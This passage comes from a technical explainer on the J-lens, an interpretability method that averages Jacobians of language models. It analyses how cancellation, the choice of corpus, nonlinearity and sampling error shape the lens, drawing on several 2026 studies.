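For example, take 100 equally common kinds of context whose responses to v have the same length and are all perpendicular to one another. The responses of two random contexts overlap only when the contexts are of the same kind, which happens 1 time in 100. The squared length of the average response is therefore 1/100 that of a single response, so the average is a tenth as long. With four kinds of context it would be half as long, so a narrow corpus leaves much more context-specific material in the lens.

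Standard results about perturbed matrices show that each singular value of J differs from the corresponding one of S by at most the size of the averaged remainder. The leading directions are guaranteed to stay close to those of S only if the gap between neighbouring singular values is clearly larger than the remainder. If the remainder has size 0.1 and the gap is 0.5, the leading subspace turns by less than 15 degrees. With the same remainder and a gap of 0.15, the bound does not limit the rotation.

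The bound uses the *absolute* overlap, so it ignores cancellation between opposed responses. In the snow example at p = 1/3, it allows an average effect of up to 94% of the typical (root-mean-square) effect, but the actual average is zero. The three-factor formula covers both opposed and unrelated responses. The bound also assumes that there is a shared part at least as large as the context-specific part. Ostrow and colleagues do not estimate η for any language model, so how much of a real lens consists of leftover context-specific effects remains an open question.

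### Why an average need not resemble its members

Averaging can also produce a matrix with a much flatter spectrum than any of the originals. For example, if one matrix stretches the first coordinate by 4 and the second by 1, and another does the reverse, both have the spectrum 4, 1. Their mean stretches both coordinates by 2.5, so its spectrum is flat. Ostrow and colleagues generalise this to many dimensions. They start from matrices that all have the same steeply falling spectrum and shuffle the stretching factors at random among a fixed set of directions. As the number of matrices grows, the spectrum of the mean becomes flat.

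Averaging can affect rotations more drastically. A quarter turn to the left and a quarter turn to the right both preserve the length of every vector, but their mean is the zero matrix. In general, if the Jacobians lie on a curved surface in the space of matrices, their mean may not lie on that surface, just as the mean of points on a circle lies inside the circle.

To see whether this happens in practice, Ostrow and colleagues computed exact Jacobians in four open models: Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B. They used 96 prompts, six from each of 16 public datasets. The datasets covered Wikipedia in six languages, three kinds of code, two kinds of mathematical text, dialogues, news, poems, contract clauses and recipes. They cut each prompt to its first 57 tokens and took derivatives from the middle layer to the last, one token ahead, at eight positions, which gave 768 matrices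 per model. They compared the 100 largest singular values of each matrix with those of the mean matrix by projecting all the spectra onto the plane that best captures the differences between individual matrices.

In all four models, the mean Jacobian differs from the individual Jacobians in both its singular values and its leading input and output directions. Both comparisons are visual, so we cannot tell from them how much the difference would affect a word list. They also cover only one lag and a deliberately broad mixture of texts. The mean over one kind of text might well be closer to the individual Jacobians for that kind.

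*Shaped SAEs* (Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) averaged the Jacobians of Gemma-2-2B at layer 12 of 26 over 1,000 prompts and found that the singular values decay rapidly. The averaged spectrum is therefore not flat, and some directions keep far more weight than others, as the theory would predict if the model treats some directions alike in most contexts.

Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues call the 1,536 directions with the largest singular values "live" and the other 768 "quiet". Removing the quiet part of hidden states improved scores on SAEBench, a set of tests for how well a representation separates meaningful features, although results on a second benchmark were more variable. They caution that quiet directions may still matter in particular contexts, which is possible under the three-factor formula. A singular value can be small because the direction has low magnitude and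 is unimportant, or because it has high magnitude but low coherence, so that it matters a great deal but differently in each context. The averaged matrix alone is not enough to distinguish these cases, because it retains only the product of the factors.

(Yan and colleagues justify the average in another way, with a result called Stein's lemma, which Ostrow and colleagues reject because it requires normally distributed hidden states.)

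### A task with known answers

To test the formula, Ostrow and colleagues needed a model whose internal features they already knew. They built one around a hidden Markov model, a random process in which each state depends only on the previous one and an observer gets only partial information about the state. Theirs has three independent hidden states, each a position on a ring, like the hand of a clock with eight hours. At every step, each hand has probability λ of advancing by a fixed number of places, give or take one. Otherwise it jumps to a random place. About one token in five reveals the positions of all three hands, and the rest are blank. To predict the next token well, a model has to store the last revealed positions and update them during the blanks.

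The best possible predictor is a Bayes filter. It keeps a belief about each hand, replaces that belief whenever a token reveals the true position, and otherwise moves it forward with less certainty. The derivative of a later belief with respect to a revealed position shrinks by a constant factor |α| with every token, rotates at the speed of the hand, and drops to zero at the next reveal, which overwrites the old information. With a reveal probability of ε, the derivative's expected size is multiplied by r = |α|(1 − ε) per token, and summing over a long range of lags gives a magnitude of |α|r/(1 − r). For λ = 0.95, |α| is 0.81, r is 0.65 and the magnitude is 1.50.

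Ostrow and colleagues then trained two-layer transformers with a 128-dimensional residual stream on 500,000 sequences of 192 tokens, repeating each experiment with eight random seeds. In the first two experiments, the transformers learned to predict as well as the filter. For each transformer, Ostrow and colleagues computed the lens at both layers from 1,000 sequences and used regression to find the directions in which it encodes each hidden state. In every experiment, the three hidden states differed in only one respect.

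| What differed | Settings | Factor affected in the ideal filter | Predicted values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence λ | 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 | Magnitude | 0.82, 1.23, 1.50 |
| Places moved per token, out of 8 | 0, 2, 4 | Lag coherence | 1, 0.35, 0.24 |
| Key mean ψ | 0, 0.75, 1 | Context coherence | 0, 0.75, 1 |

In the persistence experiment, the lens ranked the hidden states in the predicted order for every seed. The longer a hand keeps to its course, the longer an observation of it remains useful, and the greater its weight. The ranking by speed also matched the prediction in every seed at the first layer and in all but one at the second. A hand that moves four of the eight places at each token points the opposite way every time, so its effects at successive lags largely cancel.

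A further test compared a hand that stands still, apart from the random jitter, with one that moves. The moving hand has a persistence of 0.95, and the still hand's persistence is adjustable. The formula gives the persistence at which the still hand overtakes the moving one in the lens. If the moving hand makes a quarter turn per token, this is about 0.65, so steady effects can make up for a much shorter memory. The filter switched exactly at the predicted persistence. In 220 trained transformers, the switch was off by up to about 0.07, too early at one layer and too late at the other.

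### The context experiment

In the third experiment, Ostrow and colleagues reduced each ring to two places and added a key. The key is visible in every token and determines whether the next token shows a hidden state as it is or inverted. The probability of inversion is (1 − ψ)/2, where ψ is the mean of the key, so inversion never happens at ψ = 1, happens one time in eight at ψ = 0.75, and happens half the time at ψ = 0. The same visible symbol therefore moves the belief in opposite directions under the two keys. This is the snow example with effects of equal size, and the context coherence in the filter is ψ.

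The filter's update rule does not contain ψ. It uses the key it has just seen, and the correct response to a key does not change with how common inversions are. The same filter therefore has a context coherence of 1 on sequences without inversions and 0 on sequences where half the symbols are inverted, and this difference comes entirely from the reference texts.

In the transformers, the lens ranked the three hidden states in the predicted order but compressed the differences between them. Compared with the filter, context coherence at both layers was much higher for the state with ψ = 0, where effects should cancel completely, and lower for the two more coherent states. The lens was also noisier than in the other experiments. Several of its leading directions corresponded to the key, or to whether the current token revealed anything, rather than to a hidden state.

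Ostrow and colleagues suggest that transformers may be biased towards processing information in the same way regardless of context. A more mundane possibility is that regression doesn't isolate the hidden state perfectly. If the direction it finds for the ψ = 0 state also contains a trace of the reveal signal, which has the same meaning under both keys, the measured coherence would rise above zero. In either case, an effect that should cancel in the average can leave a remainder, and the theory is more reliable for ranking directions than for predicting their weights.

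Ostrow and colleagues did not test how a trained transformer's lens changes when the lens is refit on sequences with more or fewer inversions, which is the most relevant question for reference corpora. They compared different hidden states inside one model, and each lens came from sequences of the same kind as the transformer's training data. The outcome of refitting is certain for the filter, but a transformer might behave differently, since it could have learned to handle rare inversions badly, or to rely on the symbol and neglect the key.

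Ostrow and colleagues name the restriction to toy models as a limitation. The hidden states are independent by design, and a transformer can solve the task easily. In a language model, concepts overlap and nobody has a complete list of the directions that encode them. Ostrow and colleagues also did not measure the two coherences for any direction in their four language models. The identity must hold there because it is arithmetic, but we do not know which of the three factors usually determines what a real lens shows.

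### A large weight does not require a large variance

A direction's weight in the averaged Jacobian describes what would happen if a hidden state moved along it. It doesn't measure how much hidden states actually vary along that direction from one token to the next. Ostrow and colleagues prove this with a two-dimensional example. A nudge along the first direction has the same effect in every context and at every lag, so the average keeps that direction. A nudge along the second has an effect of equal size, but its sign differs at random between contexts and alternates from one lag to the next, so the average loses that direction entirely.

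Now let the hidden states have variance β along the first direction and 1 along the second. The retained direction accounts for β/(1 + β) of the variance, which is about 1% for β = 0.01 and 99% for β = 99. Changing β does not alter any of the Jacobians, so a direction that survives averaging can account for any fraction of the variance strictly between 0 and 1.

Ostrow and colleagues connect this result to the J-space's small share of the variance, and *J-Space* explains how to interpret that share. Gurnee and colleagues added J-lens vectors to their reconstruction of a hidden state until the next one helped less than a random direction of equal size. In the middle layers this happened after about 25 vectors, when the reconstruction explained at most about 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explain. This does not mean that the J-space takes up a tenth of the model's dimensions.

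The proof makes such a small share unsurprising, but it is equally compatible with 1% or 90%, so the 10% is not evidence for the theory. The share probably also has a simpler cause. Unlike in the two-dimensional example, the J-lens vectors in a real model do not all lie along a single line, and the limit on active vectors keeps the J-space small. The theory does explain how a small share of the variance can have a large effect on the output. Gurnee and colleagues found this when they split directions that encode intermediate reasoning steps into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part typically explained 10–15% of the variance but accounted for most of the ability to redirect the model's answer.

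The remainder, the part of the hidden state outside the J-space, can still contain information that the model needs. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers to distinguish sentences in which a doctor treats a nurse from sentences in which the nurse treats the doctor, using the hidden state at the end of the sentence in three open models. The classifiers identified who did what to whom with 98–99% accuracy from the full state and 95–98% from the remainder. From the J-space part, they reached only 57–59%, where guessing gives 50%.

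Cancellation might contribute to this gap. A direction that marks the doctor as the one who acted should raise the score of "doctor" when the next question is who gave the treatment, and lower it when the question is who received it. Over a general corpus, these effects would partly offset each other. Dawlah and colleagues do not propose this explanation, and the small size of the J-space part alone accounts for most of the gap. They built it from 16 vectors, and a random subspace of the same dimension did hardly better, at 59–64%. The J-space does matter for roles in at least one model. Removing the ten most active J-lens directions at the position of the person's name cut Gemma-3-27B-IT's accuracy on questions about roles from 99% to 74%. Refitting the lens on texts in which every question is about who acted would help separate the two explanations, because it would prevent the cancellation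 but keep the limit of 16 vectors.

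## Average slopes, best-fitting lines and the spread of hidden states

In the snow example, a nudge towards "December" had one fixed effect in each kind of text, and the corpus determined only how often each kind occurred. In a real network, the effect also depends on the hidden state that receives the nudge. The corpus therefore influences the average in a second way, separate from cancellation, because the program measures the slope only at the hidden states that the corpus's texts produce.

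### Where the corpus samples the slope

Take the function f(h) = h³, where h is a single number. Its slope is 3h². If h has mean μ and standard deviation σ over the corpus, the average slope is

E[3h²] = 3(μ² + σ²)

With μ = 0 and σ = 1, the average slope is 3. Raising μ to 1 increases it to 6, and doubling σ instead increases it to 12. The function is the same in all three cases, and its slope is never negative, so no slopes cancel in the average.

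Many current transformers contain a comparable curve, the SiLU function, in every layer. It multiplies its input z by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with z. Its slope is close to 0 for large negative inputs, 0.5 at zero and close to 1 for large positive inputs. Suppose one unit in a layer responds to programming syntax. A Wikipedia corpus might keep that unit on the flat part of the curve almost all the time, so the averaged Jacobian would include hardly any effect that passes through it. A corpus of code would often move the unit to the steep part. Such differences vanish only if the network is close to linear over all the states the two corpora produce.

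### From the average slope to the best-fitting line

Yan and colleagues connect the average slope to a more familiar quantity, the slope of the line that fits the data best. They treat the final-layer state, averaged over the present and later positions, as a function f of the hidden state h. Then they look for the matrix W and constant vector b that minimise the mean squared error

E‖f(h) − (Wh + b)‖²

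The solution for W is the least-squares slope, also called the regression slope:

W* = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

W* is fitted to pairs of hidden states and outputs without using derivatives, while the averaged Jacobian is computed directly from derivatives. Stein's lemma implies that the two are equal if h has a Gaussian distribution.

The proof is short for a single number h. Let p be its probability density, and assume that f(h)p(h) goes to zero as h goes to plus or minus infinity. Integration by parts then moves the derivative from f to p:

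E[f′(h)] = ∫ f′(h) p(h) dh = −∫ f(h) p′(h) dh = −E[f(h) s(h)]

where s(h) = p′(h)/p(h) is called the score of the density. So far this holds for any smooth density. A Gaussian is special because its score is a straight line, s(h) = −(h − μ)/σ². Substituting it gives

E[f′(h)] = E[f(h)(h − μ)]/σ² = Cov(f(h), h)/Var(h)

which is the least-squares slope. For f(h) = h³ with μ = 0 and σ = 1, the covariance is E[h⁴] = 3, the same as the average slope. The argument for vectors is identical, with the covariance matrix in place of σ².

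If hidden states were Gaussian and determined the output by themselves, the averaged Jacobian would be the slope of the best linear predictor of the model's later final states. Even the best linear predictor can still fit poorly. For example, if h is a standard Gaussian, the best line through h³ has slope 3 and leaves 40% of the variance of h³ unexplained. Yan and colleagues call this remainder, which no choice of slope can remove, the nonlinear error.

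For other distributions, they write the score as its Gaussian part plus a remainder r(h). The same substitution then gives an exact expression for the gap:

W* − E[J_f(h)] = E[(f(h) − E f(h)) r(h)ᵀ]

where J_f is the Jacobian of f. The gap is zero if the states are Gaussian, and also if f is linear, whatever the states look like.

Suppose h is uniform on the interval from −1 to 1. The average slope of h³ is 3 × 1/3 = 1, while the least-squares slope is E[h⁴]/E[h²] = (1/5)/(1/3) = 0.6. When used to predict h³, the average slope has a mean squared error of 0.076, against 0.023 for the least-squares slope. Because the uniform density stops abruptly at ±1, the integration by parts has an extra term from the two ends, which the formula for the gap between the two slopes must also include.

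### How far from Gaussian, and how much it matters

Yan and colleagues estimated the nonlinear error and the non-Gaussian gap layer by layer on Qwen3-8B. Both shrink as the source layer approaches the target layer, and so does the overall error, which they measured directly. They use this trend to explain why J-lens readouts from early layers are mostly noise.

The trend is weak support for that explanation. At the target layer, the function from source to target returns its input unchanged, so the averaged Jacobian, the least-squares slope and the true function are all the same. Almost any account of the lens would therefore predict that errors fall towards the target layer. Their formula for the total error is also only approximate, because it adds the squared nonlinear error to the squared size of the slope gap, while the error from a wrong slope also depends on how widely the states spread.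 In the uniform example, the squared gap is 0.16, but the wrong slope adds only 0.053 to the error because the variance of h is 1/3.

Ostrow and colleagues reject an earlier step in the argument because transformer states have heavy tails, with a few activations orders of magnitude larger than the rest. This is a sound objection to treating the averaged Jacobian as a regression slope, but how much it matters depends on the function as well as the states.

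The average slope and the least-squares slope can differ when the hidden states come from a mixture of two Gaussians. Suppose 99% of the states have standard deviation 1 and the other 1% have standard deviation 10, all with mean 0. Applying Stein's lemma to each group shows that both slopes are weighted averages of the two groups' mean slopes. The average slope weights each group by its share of the states, while the least-squares slope weights it by its share of the total variance. The 1% group therefore gets about half the weight in the least-squares slope.

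| Function | Average slope, no outliers | Average slope, 1% outliers | Least-squares slope, 1% outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| h³ | 3 | 6 | 152 |
| h, cut off at −1 and 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.38 |

Without outliers, the two slopes are equal, so the second column gives both. With outliers, the least-squares slope can be far above or well below the average slope. The lower row is probably closer to a transformer, because each layer normalises its input, which limits the influence of very large states. In that row, outliers leave the average slope unchanged but nearly halve the least-squares slope. Heavy tails therefore undermine the regression interpretation much more than the averaged Jacobian, whose definition does not require Gaussian states.

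Ostrow and colleagues did not measure the gap in a language model. Gurnee and colleagues' comparison of the J-lens with the tuned lens gives some idea of it, since the tuned lens is a kind of regression on the model's output. In the first third of the network, J-lens vectors are nearly perpendicular to the tuned lens's vectors for the same tokens. In the last few layers, the two sets almost coincide. However, the distribution of states does not explain all of the early difference. In the early layers, the linear part of the tuned lens is nearly the identity matrix, and the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from its constant term.

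### The influence of other positions

The output at a later position depends on the hidden states at many positions, and these are correlated because they come from the same text. Let h be a feature of the state at the source position, z a feature of the state at another position, and

y = a·h + b·z

The derivative of y with respect to h is a. A regression of y on h alone gives

a + b·Cov(z, h)/Var(h)

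because part of the effect of z shows up as if it came from h. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias.

For example, suppose h records a mention of Paris, z an earlier mention of France, and y the score of "French" later in the text, with a = 1 and b = 2. In a corpus of travel guides, where the two mentions often occur together, Cov(z, h)/Var(h) might be 0.5, and the regression slope would be 2. In a corpus where Paris is mentioned at the same rate whether or not France was mentioned earlier, the regression slope would be 1, but the derivative is 1 in both corpora.

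A change in how features occur together can thus change the regression slope without changing the averaged derivative. The averaged derivative can still depend on other positions. If y also contains a term c·h·z, the averaged derivative becomes a + c·E[z]. More frequent mentions of France would then change it, but pairing the same mentions with different values of h would not.

A change of corpus can also change the average slope without changing the least-squares slope. For the function h³, where h has mean 0 and variance σ², the average slope is 3σ² and the least-squares slope is κσ², where κ = E[h⁴]/σ⁴ is the kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are. If a new corpus halves the variance and doubles the kurtosis, the average slope halves while the least-squares slope stays the same.

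Omitted variables are a more serious problem for Yan and colleagues' interpretation than heavy tails, because the problem remains even if the states are Gaussian. Yan and colleagues write the later state as a function of h alone. If the later state also depends on z, a regression on h approximates its average over all contexts with the same h, which reflects the values z tends to take in those contexts. A backward pass instead holds the other positions' states at the source layer fixed. Including every position in the regression would restore the equality for Gaussian states, but would require about 524,000 predictors for a 128-token prompt and a model with 4,096 entries per state.

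### Regression slopes in place of derivatives

Gurnee and colleagues themselves used Stein's lemma in the opposite direction, to replace a derivative that is hard to compute. A word such as "blackmail", which consists of several tokens, has no J-lens vector. Their template lens supplies one. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude writes short passages that end just before the word would naturally appear. The average hidden state at the end of these passages, μ_w, then gives the direction

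t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the states over all the passages, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant that stabilises the inverse.

The difference μ_w − μ is proportional to the covariance between the hidden state and the probability that w comes next. Multiplying it by the inverse covariance of the hidden states gives a regression slope, which by Stein's lemma would equal the average gradient of that probability if the states were Gaussian. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that activations are not Gaussian and that the probability depends on more than one hidden state. They also told Claude to vary the topic, frame and register of the passages. This should weaken the correlation between a word and its usual surroundings, the part of the omitted-variable formula that a corpus designer can control.

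The template lens works better than these reservations might suggest. In a transcript about blackmail, it lists "blackmail" where the J-lens gives the fragments "black" and "ext". When the model has to name the nationality of the composer of Swan Lake, replacing the Tchaikovsky template with the Beethoven template changes its answer from "Russian" to "German". The two lenses perform about equally well on single-token concepts, and which is slightly better depends on the prompt set.

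The template lens also sometimes shows the final answer in early layers and skips the intermediate steps, as the tuned lens does. Gurnee and colleagues connect this to the fact that both methods fit a linear predictor of the output. An early state can correlate with the answer through the rest of the prompt, and a regression includes that correlation in its slope. Another weakness is that a small set of words ranks high on many transcripts where they seem irrelevant. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection on Hugging Face, offers a template lens for Qwen3.6-27B that covers over 13,000 words and phrases and scores each one by the angle between its template and the hidden state.

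The substitution fails badly in research on sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few active features out of thousands. Researchers often select features whose activity correlates with some behaviour, then try to change the behaviour by adding or removing those features. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) compared regression slopes with average derivatives for such features in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1.

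They prove that the difference between the effect a regression implies and the average first-order effect of an intervention has exactly three parts. The first is the difference between a regression slope and the mean gradient, which is zero for Gaussian states, as in Stein's lemma. The second is omitted-variable bias. The third arises when the size of the intervention correlates with the model's sensitivity across prompts, as can happen when an experimenter removes a feature that is strong in some prompts and absent in others. In their simplest example, two coordinates always have the same value and the output depends only on the second. A regression on the first coordinate gives a slope of 1, although changing that coordinate alone has no effect.

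For features selected by a statistical importance test, the average derivative was typically 2.8–4.6% as large as the regression slope, depending on the model. Guo and colleagues then selected the features with the largest regression slopes and steered along them in small steps. The derivative predicted the response almost perfectly, while the regression slope was typically 130 to 400 times too large. When they removed single features, gradients gave the correct sign of the effect in 91–97% of cases, while regressions did so in 17–35%.

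The last figure is below the 50% expected by chance partly because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as wrong. The regression uses only the final position, so it predicts zero effect for a feature that is active only earlier in the prompt. Their regressions also used groups of at most eleven prompts. Their conclusion holds after their checks for sampling noise, but a regression on a full J-lens corpus would probably not be off by such large factors.

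With few prompts or a narrow corpus, a regression can be undetermined in directions where the averaged Jacobian still has a definite value. Two prompts, for example, give hidden states that vary along a single line, so the data are compatible with any slope perpendicular to it. A backward pass at either state gives the slope in every direction, although the average then comes from very few states.

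### Multiplying a whole hidden state

If J contains the right slopes, it can predict the effect of a small nudge. But the lens multiplies J by the entire hidden state, which magnifies errors in J and requires the slopes to hold over a much longer distance.

Write the state as the mean over the corpus plus a deviation, h = μ + (h − μ). Then

J h = J μ + J (h − μ)

A regression line has a constant term that absorbs the contribution of the mean, but the lens has none, so J μ enters every readout. Suppose one entry of the mean state is 20, which is plausible because hidden states are heavy-tailed, and refitting on another corpus changes the same entry of one token's J-lens vector by 0.1. For a typical state, the token's score before normalisation shifts by 2, while the predicted effect of adding 0.1 to that entry of the state changes by only 0.01. The ranking would stay the same if every token's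 score shifted equally, but there is no reason to expect that from a refit.

A Jacobian's accuracy also depends on the distance from the point where it was computed. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) tested the Jacobian of a single transformer layer on perturbations that were multiples of a vector taken from the model. For multiples below a tenth, the prediction error was about 5%. A J-lens readout, by contrast, treats the whole state as the perturbation and covers all the remaining layers in one step.

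If a hidden state grows by 10% without changing direction, normalisation removes the difference, so everything the layer computes from the normalised state stays the same. The derivative along the state's own direction is therefore zero. Multiplying the state by the Jacobian of the layer's feed-forward update, the part that processes each position separately, gives zero even if the update is large. The SiLU function also causes an error, though a milder one. At z = 2 its value is 1.76, but its slope times its input is 1.09 × 2 = 2.18.

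One remedy is to change how the derivative is computed, as Golden (2025) does in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*. The Jacobian at one input sequence, multiplied by that input, then reproduces the model's prediction almost exactly. This works in models of up to 70 billion parameters, but each Jacobian is accurate only for its own input.

*R-lens*, a post on the Alignment Forum, applies similar changes and then averages over a corpus as usual. The backward pass treats the divisor in most normalisation steps as a constant. For SiLU it uses the ratio of output to input, which is 0.88 at z = 2. Multiplying this ratio by the input gives the correct output, 1.76. Where a layer multiplies two signals, the backward pass halves each signal's contribution, because ordinary derivatives would count the product twice.

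The resulting lens finds intermediate concepts more often than the J-lens in every model tested except the smallest dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, and the smallest mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of them. The advantage grows with model size. On a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the new lens lists "Japan" at layer 2, compared with layer 14 for the J-lens. In nearly all the models, removing the new lens's directions also reduced accuracy on 30 multi-step questions much more than removing J-lens directions did. The early layers evidently contain usable information that the ordinary derivative misses, which supports the curvature part of Yan and colleagues' explanation.

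The two lenses in each released pair were fitted on the same 25 prompts, so the choice of texts cannot explain the difference. The comparison is less controlled for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the model with the largest advantage, because the developers tried several versions of the modified lens on it and kept the one that gave the best readouts.

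## Sampling error when the kind of text stays fixed

Unlike the R-lens comparison, most comparisons involve lenses fitted on different prompts, so part of the difference between two lenses is due to chance in which prompts were sampled. To claim that English and Chinese text give different lenses, for example, one needs to know how much two lenses fitted on different samples of English text would differ.

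### Splitting the difference between two fits

Let J_A be the averaged Jacobian that an unlimited supply of texts of kind A would give, with sequence length and all other settings fixed. A fit on n_A randomly drawn prompts gives an estimate Ĵ_A = J_A + ε_A, where ε_A is the sampling error. With the same notation for texts of kind B, the difference between the two fits is

Ĵ_A − Ĵ_B = (J_A − J_B) + ε_A − ε_B

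We measure the size of the matrix by its Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In this section, ‖·‖ means this norm when applied to a matrix. Squaring the right-hand side gives three squared terms plus products between the terms. The products average to zero because each sampling error has mean zero and the two samples are independent.

Let V_A be the average of ‖X − J_A‖², where X is the matrix of one random prompt. The mean of n independent draws has 1/n of the variance of a single draw, in every entry, so ‖ε_A‖² is V_A/n_A on average. Therefore

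E‖Ĵ_A − Ĵ_B‖² = ‖J_A − J_B‖² + V_A/n_A + V_B/n_B

The first term is the corpus difference. More text reduces only the other two.

Suppose that the corpus difference is 4 and that V_A and V_B are both 400, in arbitrary units:

| Prompts per fit | Expected squared difference, same kind | Expected squared difference, different kinds | Share due to the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 84 | 5% |
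| 100 | 8 | 12 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 83% |

With ten prompts per fit, an English lens and a Chinese lens would be barely further apart than two English lenses. A researcher who fitted only one lens for each language could easily mistake 80 units of sampling error for an effect of language.

Refits make it possible to measure the split. The expected squared difference between two fits of kind A is 2V_A/n_A, so half the observed squared difference estimates the sampling term for A. In the middle row, subtracting 4 for each kind from 12 leaves a corpus difference of 4. A single fit can also give an estimate if the program keeps a running total of the squared sizes of the prompts' matrices, one number per layer. V_A is then approximately the mean squared size minus ‖Ĵ_A‖².

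All this assumes that the prompts are independent. Ten passages cut from one Wikipedia article share a topic and a style, so their matrices probably resemble each other. If the correlation between any two of them is 0.2, the variance of the mean is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large as the formula gives, and 1,000 passages from 100 articles estimate the mean about as precisely as 360 independent passages would.

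Outliers can make V itself hard to estimate. Suppose one prompt in 500 lies 30 times as far from the mean as the others. These rare prompts contribute 900/500 = 1.8 times as much to V as all the others combined. A sample of 100 prompts has an 82% chance of containing none of them, in which case the estimate of V is only a little over a third of its true value. This could plausibly happen in practice, because Gurnee and colleagues observed heavy tails, and Yan and colleagues found that a few position pairs account for much of the Jacobians' size.

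### How fast the error falls

One research engineer measured the sampling error on GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer model, by comparing fits from two sets of 128-token Wikipedia passages with no text in common. Both sets held the same kind of text, so the corpus difference was zero and the fits differed only by chance. The error fell in proportion to 1/√n, as the formula predicts. A 1/√n law has no saturation point, so going from 100 to 1,000 prompts would still remove about two thirds of the remaining error, contrary to the engineer's conclusion that the fit is saturated at about 100.

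The error at layer 4 was about four times as large as at layer 20. Error falls with the square root of the number of prompts, so it takes about 16 times as many prompts to reach the same accuracy at layer 4, or about 1,600 if 100 are enough for layer 20. One set of backward passes yields the Jacobians for every layer, so the earliest layer of interest determines how much text a fit requires.

Gurnee and colleagues measured how well the lens works instead of how much its matrix changes. They fitted lenses for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1 to 1,000 sequences and scored each on recovery and causal effect. For recovery, they plotted the fraction of intermediate concepts found in the top k words against log k and took the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1. The J-lens needed about ten sequences to beat competing methods. Increasing that to 1,000 brought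 only modest gains, although by the formula it should have cut the sampling error tenfold.

A simple model helps explain how such a noisy matrix can produce the right word. Suppose hidden states have 1,600 entries and every singular value of the true J is 1, so its Frobenius norm is √1,600 = 40. A noise matrix with the same norm and independent random entries is added to J. Each noise entry is typically about 40/1,600 = 0.025 in size. If the hidden state and the unembedding rows have length 1, the noise in each word's score is also about 0.025. A word that matches the state well might score 0.3, while the largest gain from noise among GPT-2's 50,257 words would be only about 0.1. The right word still ranks first, even though noise makes up half of the matrix's squared norm. Real sampling errors are less evenly spread because prompts differ more along some directions than others, so some words'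 scores will be noisier than this model suggests.

Such tolerance to noise would explain why some researchers get useful results from very few texts. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses a lens for Qwen3-8B fitted on 24 texts of step-by-step reasoning, each cut to 128 tokens. If V is the same, its sampling error is about 6.5 times that of a fit on 1,000 texts. The study uses the lens to count words such as "false" and "wrong", in English and Chinese, among the top ten tokens at each position of a response. Averaging these counts over many responses does not reduce the lens's sampling error, because every readout uses the same matrix. Comparisons between models are safer, because the study uses this one lens for all its models and they should share much of the error.

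*JLD* (Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik, 2026) estimated the leading sensitivity directions of an image encoder from 10 images and from 100. The two sets of directions overlapped by 0.877, where 1 means identical.

### What a similarity of 0.997 leaves open

Elie Bakouch reports that two independent fits of the same model have a similarity of about 0.997. The measure is centered kernel alignment, or CKA. It starts from a table D with one row for each of 4,096 common tokens, containing that token's J-lens vector. After subtracting the average row from every row, one takes the inner product of every pair of rows, which gives a 4,096 by 4,096 grid K = DDᵀ. The CKA of two lenses is the cosine between their grids:

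CKA = ⟨K_1, K_2⟩ / (‖K_1‖ ‖K_2‖)

where ⟨K_1, K_2⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Identical grids score 1. By Bakouch's measurements, two different models compared at matching depths score roughly 0.5 to 0.7.

Rotating all the vectors of a lens together doesn't change their inner products, so it doesn't change CKA either. CKA is therefore suitable for comparing models whose hidden states use unrelated coordinates. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) compared 23 language models from five families, using a version of CKA that corrects for small samples. In late layers, models from different families had an average CKA of 0.78. Even so, one model's lens could not be used to read another's hidden states, because the states may not even have the same number of entries.

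Murphy and Brostow also found a similarity of 0.64 when they replaced the averaged Jacobian with the identity matrix and compared only the unembedding vectors. Much of the agreement between models is therefore present without the averaged Jacobian. Two refits of one model use the same unembedding matrix, which presumably raises their CKA as well.

Resampling texts is unlikely to rotate a lens, because the model fixes the coordinates. For refits, the more serious limitation is that CKA weights each direction by the fourth power of its strength. Suppose D has 100 strong directions with singular value 10 and 500 weak ones with singular value 1.5. If a refit reproduces the strong directions exactly and replaces all the weak ones with unrelated ones, then

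CKA = (100 × 10⁴) / (100 × 10⁴ + 500 × 1.5⁴) = 0.997

The difference between the two tables is nevertheless 45% as large as either table. Bakouch's figure is good evidence that the strongest directions are stable, but the J-lens vector of a particular word may depend mostly on weaker directions. Refits of one model share their coordinates, so researchers can skip CKA and measure the cosine between the two vectors for each token.

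### From the matrix to words and scores

The top word changes only if the sampling error is larger than its lead over the runner-up. Suppose the lead is 1 in one fit and changes between fits with a standard deviation of 0.5. A refit then reverses the order about 2% of the time. With a quarter as many prompts, the standard deviation doubles and the order reverses 16% of the time. Most changes should therefore occur where two words are nearly tied. On Ministral-3-8B, refits on 100 other texts in the same language changed the top token for 1–10% of prompts, according to *Sparse Readout Prism*.

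Scores that average over many prompts should change even less, since a refit that raises a word on one prompt may lower it on another. *DANGERLENS* (2026) uses lenses to compare how accessible dangerous content remains inside safety-aligned models with different training histories. For its 4-billion-parameter models, refitting the lenses on three separate sets of 333 texts changed the difference between them by at most 0.004, and the difference stayed positive in all eight scored dimensions every time.

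Averages of this kind can stay stable even when individual matrix entries have large errors, so their stability is weak evidence that the matrix is stable. Even a precisely estimated matrix can give poor readouts.

### The GPT-2 replication

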